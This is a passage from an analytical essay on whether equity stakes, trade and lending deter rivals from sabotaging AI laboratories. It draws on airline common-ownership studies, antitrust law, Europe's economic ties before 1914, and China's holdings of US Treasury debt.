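The same reasoning gives a rough test of whether those stakes are large enough to deter sabotage. Suppose sabotage destroyed $100 of Anthropic's profits and Google captured a share D of them. Google would gain 100 × D dollars and lose $13.40 through its stake. Leaving aside the cost of the attack and the risk of punishment, sabotage would be profitable if D exceeded 13.4 per cent. Few companies make models that could replace Claude, so D might well be higher. For Amazon the threshold is 14.6 per cent. Fewer of Claude's customers would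 probably switch to Amazon's Nova than to Google's models, but some would switch to OpenAI, in which Amazon has also invested.

The best-known evidence that shared ownership affects prices comes from airlines. The same investment funds held large stakes in several American airlines, though the airlines did not own one another. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, tracked fares on each route as the overlap among the airlines' shareholders changed. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. Fares also rose with the overlap created by the fund manager BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a competitor, Barclays Global Investors, a deal that had little to do with airlines.

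Other economists dispute this. The study's measure of common ownership combines shareholder data with each airline's share of the traffic on a route. In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) found that the link with fares came from the traffic shares, not the shareholders. They also found that the study's result changed with assumptions about who controls an airline during bankruptcy. *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Kennedy, O'Brien, Song and Waehrer, 2017) also found no evidence of higher fares. O'Brien had helped develop the original theory.

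The doubts apply less to Amazon and Google than to investment funds. A fund can weaken competition only if the airlines' managers take its other holdings into account, and economists disagree about why they would. Google, by contrast, owns its Anthropic shares directly and sets Gemini's prices itself. Even so, an effect on air fares would not show that a stake can prevent sabotage, because sabotage might be worth far more to the attacker than a few extra customers.

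### Softer competition and safer AI

An owner that competes less hard with its rival on price or speed does not necessarily want that rival to be careful. Suppose a safety test would cost Anthropic $10 billion in delayed sales and prevent an accident with an expected cost of $4 billion to Anthropic and $50 billion to everyone else. The test would benefit society overall but leave Anthropic's shareholders $6 billion worse off. Amazon would bear 14.6 per cent of that loss, so its stake alone would give it a reason to oppose the test.

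If an accident led the government to restrict every developer, Amazon could lose money on its own models and cloud business as well as on its shares in Anthropic. That risk could give Amazon a reason to share safety research with Anthropic and to want careful testing there, though it would still ignore much of the harm to people outside the industry.

Owning a stake in a rival could also make a developer less reckless. In the race model, a trailing developer takes fewer risks to catch up if losing matters less to it. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, but Anthropic does not own part of them, so this effect would apply only to Amazon and Google.

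Nvidia benefits when all its customers keep buying chips, so it has no obvious reason to want any of them sabotaged. But it also benefits when they race to develop AI quickly. If the developers agreed to train fewer or smaller models, Nvidia could lose sales even as its shares in them became safer.

SpaceX's lease may have slowed its own AI work while helping Anthropic. Udinmwen (2026), in *'Sell compute because we can't compete'*, reports that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine while SpaceX rents computers to Anthropic and Google. Each chip SpaceX uses for its own models now costs it the rent a competitor would pay. Anthropic gets compute sooner than it could have built it, so the lease has not clearly slowed the race as a whole.

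### The antitrust objection

A larger stake in a rival discourages sabotage more, but it also discourages price cuts. Because antitrust law protects competition, it limits how far AI companies can rely on ownership to deter sabotage.

The main American rule, Section 7 of the Clayton Act, forbids a company to buy shares in another where the effect may be to reduce competition substantially. The Act exempts shares that a company buys purely as an investment and does not use to reduce competition, an exemption that is easier to claim for non-voting shares. A minority stake can still break the law. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont because its 23 per cent stake in General Motors helped it sell paint and fabrics to the carmaker. Cloud companies that own part of a large customer are in a similar position. Section 8 also generally bars one person from sitting on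 the boards of two competitors, which makes it harder for a rival to monitor a laboratory from inside.

Regulators have examined the AI stakes but have not undone them. Lina Khan opened an inquiry in January 2024 as head of the Federal Trade Commission, and said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. After winning a case about Google's dominance of internet search, the Department of Justice asked a court in November 2024 to make Google sell its AI investments, including its Anthropic shares. Anthropic objected, and the department dropped the request in March 2025.

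One reply to the objection is that the law can allow companies to cooperate on safety without allowing them to fix prices. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examine forms of cooperation that might make AI safer, including a promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to building human-level AI and to help it instead. They find tensions with European competition law and suggest ways to design the cooperation to reduce them.

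Congress has created antitrust exemptions for other purposes. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the legal risk of joint research by requiring courts to weigh its benefits and by limiting damages for ventures that notify the government. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let companies share information about computer attacks without breaking antitrust law. A similar exemption could let AI companies share safety test results, and a clear rule on reporting attempted sabotage would also make it easier to identify who was responsible.

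Such an exemption would not protect an equity stake that raised prices. It also would not clearly cover an agreement to train models more slowly, since antitrust law exists partly to prevent firms from restricting output. Developers would probably need a new law or a government-run scheme for such an agreement.

### Whether the ties have restrained anyone

There is no public evidence that any of these companies has attacked another's computers or corrupted its models. But the same is true of large American developers that own no part of one another, so the ties may not be what prevents sabotage. Covert sabotage might also go unnoticed.

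In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced access to Claude for Windsurf, a maker of coding software, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Anthropic was protecting its own business and had no stake in either company. SpaceX has not cut off Anthropic's compute, but their contract does not yet allow it to, and stopping now would cost SpaceX a third of its revenue. The period after January 2027 will be a better test of whether SpaceX will keep supplying a rival, particularly if compute is still scarce.

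The ties have not prevented public hostility. In November 2026 Musk mocked Anthropic's fears about superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). SpaceX was collecting rent from Anthropic at the time. The deterrent may be working, since SpaceX would lose billions by cancelling the lease but loses nothing when Musk insults its tenant. It is equally possible that SpaceX has had no wish to interfere.

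Some evidence suggests that a large stake does not stop its owner from racing. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI seems to have held it back more than its shares in the company did. For several years the contract prevented Microsoft from pursuing human-level AI on its own. The two companies removed that restriction in October 2025, and within two weeks Microsoft, which owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI at the time, had announced a team to build its own superintelligence.

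Anthropic has not relied on its investors to slow it down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the October filing to mean that most measures to slow development would have to cover the whole industry, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. Anthropic still announced on 30 November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment.

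A proper test would compare developers before and after a competitor bought a stake in them, and with similar developers that had no such owner. Researchers could look at how long each company tested its models before release and whether it shared security warnings. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. It would be hard to do well because there are only a few leading developers, and investors tend to choose those already succeeding.

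Courts also protect American AI firms from one another. If Google attacked Anthropic's data centres, Anthropic could sue, prosecutors could charge the people responsible, and a court could order Google to pay far more than its shares in Anthropic had lost. xAI, for example, sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, alleging that OpenAI had hired its staff to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. Courts also keep the chance of collecting on a stake, h in the earlier calculation, close to 1. The United States and China lack this protection because no court above them could enforce a stake in the same way, and either government could block the other's holdings by law.

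## Europe in 1914

Critics of commercial peace theory cite the First World War more often than any other case. In August 1914 Germany went to war with Russia, Britain and France, which together accounted for about a third of its foreign trade. Like the United States and China today, these governments had no court with authority over them.

### Trade, coal and credit

The figures that Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, give for 1913 show how much Germany and its future enemies relied on one another:

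| | Share of Germany's trade | Germany's share of that country's trade |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Britain | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| France | 7.0% | 11.7% |

Germany's total trade was worth about 38 per cent of its national output, so its trade with these three countries was worth roughly 12 per cent. Ending that trade would have cost Germany less than 12 per cent of its output, since its firms could have sold some of the goods elsewhere. Austria-Hungary, which started the fighting, did only about 11 per cent of its trade with the same three countries.

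Some of the ties were physical. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*, Berlin relied on British coal almost as much as on coal from the German region of Silesia, and six German factories in Russia made 80 per cent of the country's chemicals.

London supplied much of the credit for world trade. A merchant could pay a foreign supplier with a bill of exchange, a promise to pay in pounds after about three months, which a London bank guaranteed for a fee. The supplier could sell the bill to a local bank and get the money at once. 1914-1918-online's *War Finance* (2018) estimates that such bills from London financed more than 60 per cent of world trade in 1912, though a London Review of Books review of Richard Roberts's *Saving the City* puts the share at about half. Britain also handled some two-thirds of the world's marine insurance. Its companies operated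 70 per cent of the telegraph cables, and its ships carried 55 per cent of seaborne trade. A war with Britain therefore threatened Germany's trade with neutral countries as well.

### What Norman Angell argued

In *The Great Illusion*, a bestseller first published in 1909, the journalist Norman Angell argued that these ties made conquest unprofitable. A German army could loot British factories, but doing so would destroy a source of profit for investors in Germany.

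The illusion in Angell's title is the belief that a country can enrich itself by conquest. A government that holds this belief may well start a war that ruins it, so Angell did not argue that war was impossible. The reviewer in the London Review of Books is less charitable and faults Angell for assuming that the threat of a financial crisis would stop governments from fighting. In *The Fraying Bonds of Peace*, Mulligan (2026) considers the economic argument well founded.

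An attacker's equity stake in its rival can make sabotage a net loss for the attacker, but the stake deters sabotage only if the people who would order it would notice the loss and care about it.

### The financial panic of July and August

On 23 July 1914 Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum that many people took for a pretext to invade. Investors across Europe rushed to turn their holdings into cash. Between 20 and 30 July, shares in the mining company Rio Tinto fell by 24 per cent and those in the Canadian Pacific Railway by 15 per cent. The stock exchanges in Vienna and Budapest closed on 26 July. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July, for the first time since it was founded in 1801.

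The market for bills of exchange broke down at the same time. Foreign merchants normally paid their debts to London by buying new bills, but from 27 July London's merchant banks stopped guaranteeing new bills because they feared having to pay if the merchants could not. Even solvent merchants then had no practical way to send money to London, since the approach of war made it almost impossible to ship gold. Missed payments made the banks even less willing to lend.

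Bankers mostly tried to save their own firms by calling in loans, withdrawing money from the Bank of England and hoarding gold. Many businessmen also wanted peace. Gartzke and Lupu quote the historian Joachim Remak, who counted businessmen on all sides "among the strongest advocates of peace" in 1914, as in earlier crises.

Financial pressure had seemed to work in 1911, when Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco to challenge France's attempt to take control there. French lenders withdrew short-term loans from Berlin, share prices fell heavily, and German financiers urged their government to calm the dispute. Germany backed down, though it had other reasons too, including a navy too weak to face France backed by Britain.

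In 1914 the panic came too late to have the effect it had in 1911. Austria-Hungary was bombarding Belgrade three days after the Vienna exchange closed, and investors were reacting to decisions that governments had already made. The panic also hit every financial centre at once, whereas in 1911 it had hit Berlin, where the government needed to back down. It did some of its worst damage in London, although Britain had not started the dispute.

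Governments then took over much of the loss. On 2 August Britain postponed payment on bills of exchange, and more than thirty countries declared similar delays. Britain also printed extra banknotes, and the Bank of England offered to take £120 million of unsaleable assets from the banks. The support amounted to 40 per cent of all public expenditure. Britain entered the war on 4 August. Its banks reopened on 7 August without a run, and the government was soon borrowing from them to pay for the fighting.

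A government planning to sabotage a foreign AI laboratory could compensate its own citizens who held shares there. This would remove their reason to object, but the government would have to pay for it.

### Whether interdependence failed

The simplest explanation for why Europe went to war despite its economic ties is that such ties do little to prevent war once governments believe their security is at stake. Gartzke and Lupu reply that one war cannot refute a claim about what makes war less likely. France and Germany kept detailed plans for invading each other for more than forty years without using them. Judging the effect of trade from 1914 alone ignores the crises that ended peacefully.

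Oneal and Russett instead defend the theory by arguing that trade restrains governments mainly when they are democratic, and that Germany was not democratic enough. If they are right, 1914 does not refute the theory, but the theory is less reassuring about a rivalry that includes China.

### Allies with less to lose

Gartzke and Lupu divide Europe into two groups. Britain, France, Germany and Russia traded heavily with one another, and each pair's trade averaged 10.3 per cent of each partner's total. The average among the eastern powers was 5 per cent. Russia belongs to both groups because it traded a great deal with the west and little with its neighbours in the Balkans.

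Crises in the first group ended without war. Britain and France came close to fighting over Siam in 1893 and over East Africa in 1898. In 1904, Russian warships mistook British fishing boats for Japanese ships and fired on them. France and Germany clashed over Morocco in 1905 and again in 1911. In the east, wars broke out in the 1870s, in 1885, in 1897 and twice in 1912–13. Austria-Hungary and Serbia had lost much of their trade with each other because Austria-Hungary stopped buying Serbian livestock in 1906 and Serbia found other customers.

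The war spread west through alliances. In 1909 Russia gave way after Germany threatened war over Bosnia. During the Balkan wars Germany refused to back Austria-Hungary's ambitions, and Russia gave way again. Each retreat made the next more embarrassing. Everyone knew that a general war would ruin trade, so German and Russian threats were hard to believe. Germany and Russia made their threats more convincing by promising firmer support to Austria-Hungary and Serbia respectively, which had less trade to lose. In July 1914 the German foreign minister expected that strong support for Austria-Hungary would keep Russia quiet, while Russian officials expected Germany and Austria-Hungary to back down if Russia stood firm.

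This account explains where the war began better than why it spread. Nearly half of Russia's trade was with Germany, yet the two went to war. Mulligan and Levy (2019), in *Rethinking Power Politics in an Interdependent World, 1871–1914*, think the contrast between east and west is overstated, because the Balkan states also borrowed on international capital markets. The account also assumes that each side misjudged how far the other would go. Harrison (2014), in *Myths of the Great War*, considers it a myth that the war broke out inadvertently. If German leaders wanted a war in 1914, as some historians believe, they could have started one without misjudging Russia.

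Gartzke and Lupu find some further support in what other countries did after August 1914. Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden traded extensively and stayed neutral, whereas Bulgaria, Romania and Turkey traded less and entered the war. But small countries with powerful neighbours have other reasons to stay out of a war. Germany also invaded Belgium, though it was as closely integrated as any of the neutral four.

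### Expectations of future trade

Dale Copeland, a political scientist, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that whether trade discourages war depends on the trade a government expects in future. A state that depends on trade has good reason to keep the peace if it expects that trade to continue, but it may fight before its economy declines if it expects others to cut it off.

McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, discuss a numerical example from Copeland's book. A state that would produce 100 units without trade can specialise and produce 110 with it. If its partners then cut it off, output drops to 85 because its economy has come to depend on them. The same dependence can therefore favour peace or war, depending on whether the government expects trade to continue. Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objects that the state could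 reorganise its economy and return to 100. Whether a temporary fall is worth a war depends on how far ahead leaders look, and Shea finds that Copeland sets no limit on this.

According to the theory, Germany had become more aggressive by 1914 because it had grown steadily more pessimistic since the 1890s about its access to foreign markets. Rising tariffs between Germany and Russia before the war are consistent with this explanation. Mulligan and Levy object that the pessimism began about twenty years before the war. They add that in 1913 and 1914 many German political and business leaders still expected peace and trade to strengthen their country.

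Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, doubts that the theory is as new as Copeland suggests. Any argument from opportunity cost already concerns the future, because a government cannot avoid losses it has already suffered. Gartzke also thinks that looking ahead does not solve the problem of relative gains if both rivals foresee that trade will strengthen one of them more. If their expectations differ, their beliefs are the cause of war, and Copeland explains too little about how leaders form them.

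The disagreement among German leaders supports Gartzke on this point, since the same trade figures made some hopeful and others fearful. Copeland's idea is still useful for designing an equity stake, because h in the earlier calculation falls as soon as an owner expects a ban on dividends, even if it still receives them.

Gartzke questions whether trade losses are large enough to matter, since big wars cost so much that lost trade seldom changes the total greatly. Gartzke found that fewer than 4 per cent of pairs of states since the Second World War traded enough for the loss to fundamentally alter the cost of a war. Sabotage costs far less than a war, so a trade loss of the same size could matter more in deciding whether to hack a laboratory.

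### How easily states replaced lost trade

Gowa and Hicks (2015), in *Commerce and Conflict*, measured how the war affected trade. They found that the warring states switched to other trading partners, at a cost that was small compared with the war's other costs. They conclude that trade deters less when a state can easily reach other markets. On this view, 1914 does not contradict the theory of commercial peace, because the trade at stake was so easy to replace that the risk of losing it deterred no one.

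By contrast, *Collateral Damage*, a study of wars since 1870, found large and lasting damage to the trade of both warring and neutral countries. The two results can both be true, since even a large trade loss may be small compared with the other costs of a world war.

Germany also had much more trouble finding substitutes than its enemies did. The British and French blockade cut its exports and shipping income, and threats to blacklist banks helped shut it out of New York's loan market, where it raised only $35 million in private loans between 1914 and 1917. Counting only Germany's trade with its enemies understates its exposure, because Britain's position in shipping and finance also put much of its trade with neutral countries at risk.

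Having several suppliers of compute would likewise protect an AI developer only if its rival could not frighten the others away.

### When economic pressure leads to rearmament

Mulligan and Levy use trade and finance to explain both the long peace and its end. These ties made a general war more costly, but they also gave governments new ways to put pressure on one another. Governments used loans, trade deals, railways and teams of advisers to win influence in smaller states. Austria-Hungary and Russia lacked Britain and France's skill at this and turned to military threats to compensate.

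Mulligan's later work adds Germany and Italy to the list and dates the change to between autumn 1911 and spring 1914. The Moroccan crisis was an important step in that change. Gartzke and Lupu treat the crisis as a success for interdependence, because financial pressure helped to avert a war. In Mulligan's account, Germany learned from it that France could hurt it through the Berlin money market and responded partly by enlarging its army, and other states armed in reply.

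This explanation for 1914 fits the timing best, because it can account for why ties that had restrained governments for forty years stopped doing so within three years. But a theory in which interdependence causes both peace and war is hard to prove wrong, and the collapse of Ottoman power in the Balkans would have given Austria-Hungary and Russia reasons to arm in any case.

If Mulligan is right, using an economic tie as a weapon can weaken it. A state that suspends a contract to halt a rival's AI project may succeed the first time, but the rival will then look for chips and data centres that nobody can withhold, and may also invest in the means to retaliate. The costly signals that Gartzke and colleagues recommend would therefore work best if governments used them rarely.

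### Shared ownership across the front

A few businesses before the First World War resembled AI companies that own parts of one another. The Nobel Dynamite Trust, a London company formed in 1886, owned explosives makers in both Britain and Germany. British, French and German armour makers shared patents through the Harvey United Steel Company. The Harvey company closed before the war began, and the Nobel trust did not survive it.

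These companies are a weak test of whether cross-ownership deters an attack. Their owners did not decide whether to go to war, and war brings arms makers more orders, whereas a laboratory that loses its model to sabotage gets no such compensation. But the companies show that governments could go to war while their arms industries still shared owners.

Iron mining is a closer parallel. German companies helped finance mines in the French district of Longwy-Briey, which Gartzke and Lupu cite as evidence that French and German capitalists worked together willingly. Germany occupied the district during the war and used it to its own advantage. German investment had given Germany a reason to want the mines undamaged, but not to leave them in French hands. A state with a stake in a rival's data centre might likewise avoid bombing it but still try to steal the models inside.

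Foreign investment as a whole is a more direct test of the idea of an economic hostage. According to 1914-1918-online, Germany held 21 to 25 billion marks of investments abroad in 1914, at least half of them in enemy territory. France had 10 to 12 per cent of its foreign investments in enemy territory, and Britain had only 1.3 per cent. Britain, France and Russia passed laws against trading with the enemy and confiscated German and Austro-Hungarian businesses and private property. Germany sold about a fifth of its foreign investments, along with some gold, to raise money in neutral countries.

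Germany thus had by far the most to lose, but the risk to its property abroad did not deter it from going to war. Britain had so little at risk in enemy territory that it could seize German property without much fear of retaliation. Cross-ownership protects both sides only if each holds something of similar value within the other's reach. Even then, a government that expects to win may count on getting its property back in the peace settlement.

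### What carries over to AI rivals

Europe's alliances suggest that a tie between the two leading AI powers could fail to keep the peace because of a third country outside it. Gartzke and Lupu (2014) warn that the main danger now comes from states with little trade to lose, such as North Korea. Suppose that American and Chinese developers owned shares in one another, and hackers from a country allied to China damaged an American laboratory. The shares would not have deterred the hackers, and the United States might blame China, which might feel bound to defend its ally. Germany kept the Balkan wars from spreading in 1912 and 1913 partly by refusing to support everything its ally wanted. A government with a stake in a rival's AI could likewise warn its allies that they would act at their own risk.

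The fear of losing the chance to act also applies to AI rivals. Once Russia began to mobilise in July 1914, Germany preferred to fight at once, because it planned to defeat France before facing Russia and every day of delay made that harder. It stood to lose the same trade as a month earlier, but waiting had become more dangerous. A state that believes its rival is weeks away from a decisive AI system would be in a similar position. It might also be more likely to misjudge how much time it has, since a training run, unlike a mobilisation, can be kept secret.

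Finally, most governments in 1914 made their financial plans for a war of a few months, or a year at most. Germany's treasury and central bank chose ways of raising money that were quick but hard to sustain, because the army hoped for an early victory. Planning for a short war understates the cost of breaking an economic tie, which grows with time. If a tie earns a state $50 billion a year, a three-month conflict costs it $12.5 billion in lost income, and a four-year conflict costs $200 billion. Officials who plan a cyberattack may also be tempted to assume a short conflict, since the operation itself can be over in days, but the freeze on their country's assets could last for years.

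## China's holdings of United States debt

In the 2000s China became one of the largest lenders to the United States, and officials in both countries worried about what would happen if the lending stopped. The Chinese state owned most of China's U.S. assets, so its own savings were at risk, whereas most of the investors who lost money in 1914 were private.

### The balance of financial terror

China lent the money mainly to help its exporters. They earned dollars, and selling those dollars for renminbi, the Chinese currency, would have raised the renminbi's value and made Chinese goods more expensive abroad. As the Congressional Research Service's *China's Holdings of U.S. Securities* explains, China's central bank bought the dollars instead and invested many of them in American securities. The largest part went into Treasury bonds, which are loans to the US government that pay fixed interest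 and are repaid on a set date.

In March 2004 Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, described the mutual dependence between the United States and its foreign creditors as a "balance of financial terror". That October, his paper *The U.S. Current Account Deficit and the Global Economy* (Summers 2004) put the American current account deficit, roughly the gap between what a country pays foreigners and what it earns from them, at more than $600 billion a year, much of it financed by foreign governments. Summers agreed that Japan and China had little reason to sell their American bonds suddenly, since doing so would hurt their own economies, but he thought it imprudent for the United States to depend on that.

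The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. Setser (2024), in *Power and Financial Interdependence*, points out that if China sold its American bonds, the United States could not retaliate in kind, because its government owned far fewer Chinese bonds than China owned American ones. China's main reason for restraint was the damage that selling would do to China itself.

### How a sale would hurt both sides

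A large sale of Treasury bonds lowers their price. Because the interest payments are fixed, a buyer who pays less earns a higher return, and the US government then has to offer a similar return on new bonds. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2007 estimate that a Chinese move out of long-term American securities could raise US interest rates by as much as half a percentage point. At the end of 2012 the government owed $9.9 trillion to lenders other than its own trust funds. An extra half point would have cost it about $50 billion a year once new bonds had replaced all the old ones. Companies and home buyers would also have paid more to borrow, and if other foreign investors had panicked, the economy could have gone into recession.

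China would lose money on the bonds it had not yet sold. Suppose it still held $1 trillion of them, and their price fell by 5 per cent for each percentage point that interest rates rose. A half-point rise would cost China $25 billion, which it could avoid by keeping the bonds until the US government repaid them. The fall in the dollar would cost China more. If the dollar lost 10 per cent against the renminbi, the bonds would be worth $100 billion less in Chinese currency, and waiting for repayment would not help. Drezner (2010) estimated in *U.S. Debt to China*, testimony to a congressional commission, that a 10 per cent rise in the renminbi would cost China 3 per cent of its national output in losses on its reserves alone.

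Chinese exporters would suffer too, because Americans would have less to spend and Chinese goods would cost more. In 2012 the United States bought $426 billion of Chinese goods, about a fifth of China's exports.

If China moved out of dollars, it would have to invest its money somewhere else. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The balance of financial terror, circa August 9, 2007* (2007) considers what would happen if China bought euros, which would push the euro up against the dollar. If China let the renminbi fall with the dollar, cheaper Chinese exports would cause a quarrel with Europe. If it let the renminbi rise, the United States would get the stronger renminbi that Congress had been demanding.

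The threat is weakest at the first step, because the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, can create dollars and buy whatever China sells. It bought more than $2 trillion of securities between March 2009 and mid-2013, when China's holdings of all American securities were about $1.6 trillion. Setser admits he largely missed this possibility before the autumn of 2008. However, such purchases can add to inflation, and the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in September 2026 to bring inflation down. Rescuing the bond market would therefore be harder to reconcile with its interest-rate policy than it was in 2009.

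### Which side was the hostage

The United States needed new loans, while China needed the United States to protect the value of the loans China had already made. In Schelling's and Williamson's sense, China had handed over a hostage. Two Chinese economists quoted in the 2007 analysis, He Fan and Zhang, wrote in 2006 that large reserves had put Asian economies "in a position as hostage" to a sudden fall in the dollar. *Bad Debts* (2009), the Strauss Center's summary of a talk, reports Drezner as saying that a debt to China of a couple of billion dollars is the borrower's problem, but a debt of $2.3 trillion is China's.

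The United States could reduce the value of China's holdings without seizing them, by running policies that weakened the dollar. In March 2009 the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, publicly admitted he was "a little bit worried" about the safety of China's American assets. Seizure has also seemed more likely since the freeze of Russia's reserves in 2022. Setser thinks China would probably lose access to its reserves in a crisis over Taiwan.

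China nevertheless kept adding to its holdings of American debt for years. After opposition in Congress stopped the Chinese oil company CNOOC from buying an American competitor in 2005, China bought more American bonds than before. According to the 2007 analysis, China was already losing money on each purchase, because the dollar was bound to fall against the renminbi eventually. The whole country would bear that loss, but exporters, who had more influence over policy, gained from the cheap renminbi. If so, the exporters' need for American customers did more to discourage China from selling the bonds than the value of the bonds did.

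### What the loans bought

*Bad Debts* (Drezner, 2009) tested whether a creditor can turn loans into political concessions from a great power. It examined two disputes, one over American rules for sovereign wealth funds (government-owned investment funds) and the other over protecting Chinese investments in the United States. Drezner concluded that credit helped China resist American demands but could not force the United States to change its policies. Creditors had more power when several acted together.

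In the 2010 testimony, Drezner found no appreciable effect of China's holdings on American policy towards Taiwan, Iran or naval surveillance. China had obtained at most milder American language on human rights and a delay in a presidential meeting with the Dalai Lama. Lending gave China more influence over small countries. In 2007 China bought $300 million of Costa Rica's bonds and gave it $150 million in aid, and in exchange Costa Rica switched its diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing.

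Some Chinese figures threatened to sell US debt. After the United States announced an arms sale to Taiwan in early 2010, Major General Luo Yuan suggested dumping some US government bonds in response. But China's reported holdings of Treasury bonds rose by about $265 billion that year. Drezner observed that such threats always seemed to come from officials with no influence over economic policy. The US Defense Department told Congress in 2012 that the threat was not credible and that carrying it out would have a limited effect.

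A Chinese fund with shares in an American laboratory would probably have similar trouble using them as leverage. Threatening to sell them might embarrass the laboratory but would be unlikely to make the US government halt a training run.

### The mortgage bonds of 2008

The closest the two countries came to a test involved agency bonds, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac issued to borrow money. These two companies had government backing and supported much of the American mortgage market. By June 2008 China held $527 billion of agency bonds, slightly more than it held in Treasury bonds. Falling house prices were pushing both companies towards collapse, and the US government had not yet promised to rescue them.

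Henry Paulson, who was US Treasury secretary in 2008, wrote in a memoir that top Russian officials had approached China that summer, proposing that the two countries sell their Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bonds together to force the United States to rescue the companies. Paulson heard about this in Beijing during the Olympics, and wrote that China had declined. A spokesman for Vladimir Putin denied the story, according to The Dartmouth (2010), and HousingWire's *China denies discussing dumping US mortgage bonds* reports that China's foreign ministry also denied any such discussion. The claim therefore rests on Paulson's second-hand account, and he did not know how serious the Russians were.

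Russia and China both ended 2008 with fewer agency bonds. Steil and Walker, in *The Dangers of Debt*, calculate that Russia sold $170 billion of them that year and that China sold nearly $50 billion between June and December. Setser puts China's reduction at $37 billion and thinks it could have come largely from not replacing bonds that the companies repaid, which would still have withdrawn money from a troubled market. According to The Japan Times (2015), Chinese officials had told Paulson that they would not sell, but also would not buy until others did.

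China had good reasons to refuse a joint sale. It would have lost heavily on its own bonds, and Paulson believed the losses could have caused a political crisis in China. It also had a less destructive way to get the rescue that Russia wanted to force, because American officials were constantly phoning to reassure it. The United States took control of both companies in September and promised each up to $100 billion. Setser considers this the best example of the fear of Chinese sales affecting American policy, but adds that the rescue would probably have happened anyway. China held only about 7 per cent of the companies' debt, and the American mortgage market could not have functioned without the two companies.

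China stopped holding back from selling agency bonds once the Federal Reserve began buying them in 2009. The Fed's purchases let China sell without driving down the price, and China's holdings soon fell to about $200 billion.

### How China reduced its lending

China's reported holdings of Treasury bonds peaked in 2013, according to investingLive (2026). The Congressional Research Service gives the figure for June 2013, and the U.S. Treasury's *Major Foreign Holders of Treasury Securities* gives the figures for 2025 and June 2026. The latest figure comes from Yicai Global's *China Cuts US Treasury Holdings in September to Lowest Level* (2026).

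| Date | China's reported Treasury holdings |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | $1,276 billion |
| June 2025 | $731 billion |
| December 2025 | $684 billion |
| June 2026 | $633 billion |
| September 2026 | about $564 billion |

The September figure was the lowest since July 2008. China's share of all foreign holdings fell from 22.8 per cent in June 2013 to about 6 per cent. Some of the decline reflects lower bond prices. China's holdings fell by $27 billion in September 2026, when an index of Treasury bonds dropped 2.2 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *外国持有美债创一年新低，中法减持最多* (2026). If China's bonds fell as much as the index, lower prices explain about half of that month's decline.

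The reported figures also omit bonds that China keeps in other countries with custodians, firms that hold securities for their owners. Belgium's reported holdings rose by $17 billion in September to $508 billion, and analysts believe that some of these bonds belong to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Finding China in the U.S. TIC Data* estimates these holdings by attributing to China 20 per cent of the Treasury bonds reported for Belgium, Britain, France and Luxembourg. That would have added about $450 billion to China's reported holdings in June 2026, for a total of nearly $1.1 trillion. The method is rough, and attributing 30 per cent would add another $225 billion.

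China had several reasons to lend the United States less. Its reserves were no longer growing quickly, so it had less new money to invest. Chinese critics objected to financing a rival at low interest, and from about 2010 the government put more of its foreign currency into loans to developing countries and into overseas companies. Those loans were risky too, and Zambia and Sri Lanka later defaulted. China also wanted protection from American sanctions. Its holdings with American custodians fell right after the United States and its allies froze Russia's reserves, although it may have moved many of the bonds to other custodians rather than selling them.

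Relations worsened during much of this period. In 2018 the US Defense Department's annual report on China examined the growth of its military, and Garamone, in *DoD Report Details China's Growing Military, Economic Power*, called China "certainly an adversary". Hostility may have reduced China's lending by raising fear of sanctions, and slower growth in reserves would have reduced it anyway, so the decline does not show that lower lending caused the hostility. Lower lending has also not always coincided with worse relations. According to Deseret News (2026), the department's report of December 2025 called relations "stronger than they have been in many years", when reported holdings were at their lowest since 2008. The report credited President Trump for the improvement, so its assessment was not neutral.

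### What the debt did not deter

The loans probably helped to discourage a financial attack, but there is little sign that they discouraged anything else. *Covering Your Assets*, in The National Interest, points out that China withheld its support for the Iraq war at the United Nations while its central bank bought bonds that helped pay for the war. In May 2014, when reported holdings were still close to their peak, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies to steal secrets. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the Pentagon's 2025 report found that China's continued military build-up was leaving the United States increasingly vulnerable. In July 2024, Chinese and Russian bombers flew together for the first time into the zone off Alaska where the United States requires aircraft to identify themselves.

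Nor did the United States treat its lender gently. Setser notes that fear of Chinese bond sales did not constrain Trump's trade policy.

There is reason to doubt that owning American bonds has restrained China's spying or military buildup. The US government repays its bonds whether or not a hacker has stolen a company's designs, so China loses no money on them by spying unless the United States retaliates against the bonds. The same is true of covert sabotage against one AI laboratory. Still, China might have spied more or armed faster if it had owned no American bonds, and there is no comparable country without them to check against.

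### Bonds and shares compared

Lending directly to a laboratory would create a closer tie than lending to its government, but still a weaker one than owning its shares. Suppose a laboratory is worth $1,000 billion and owes $100 billion. One foreign investor holds $10 billion of its debt and another holds $10 billion of its shares. The laboratory must repay its lenders before its shareholders get anything, so the two holdings change in value as follows (leaving interest aside):

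| Value of the laboratory | Lender's holding | Shareholder's holding |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 billion | $10 billion | $21.1 billion |
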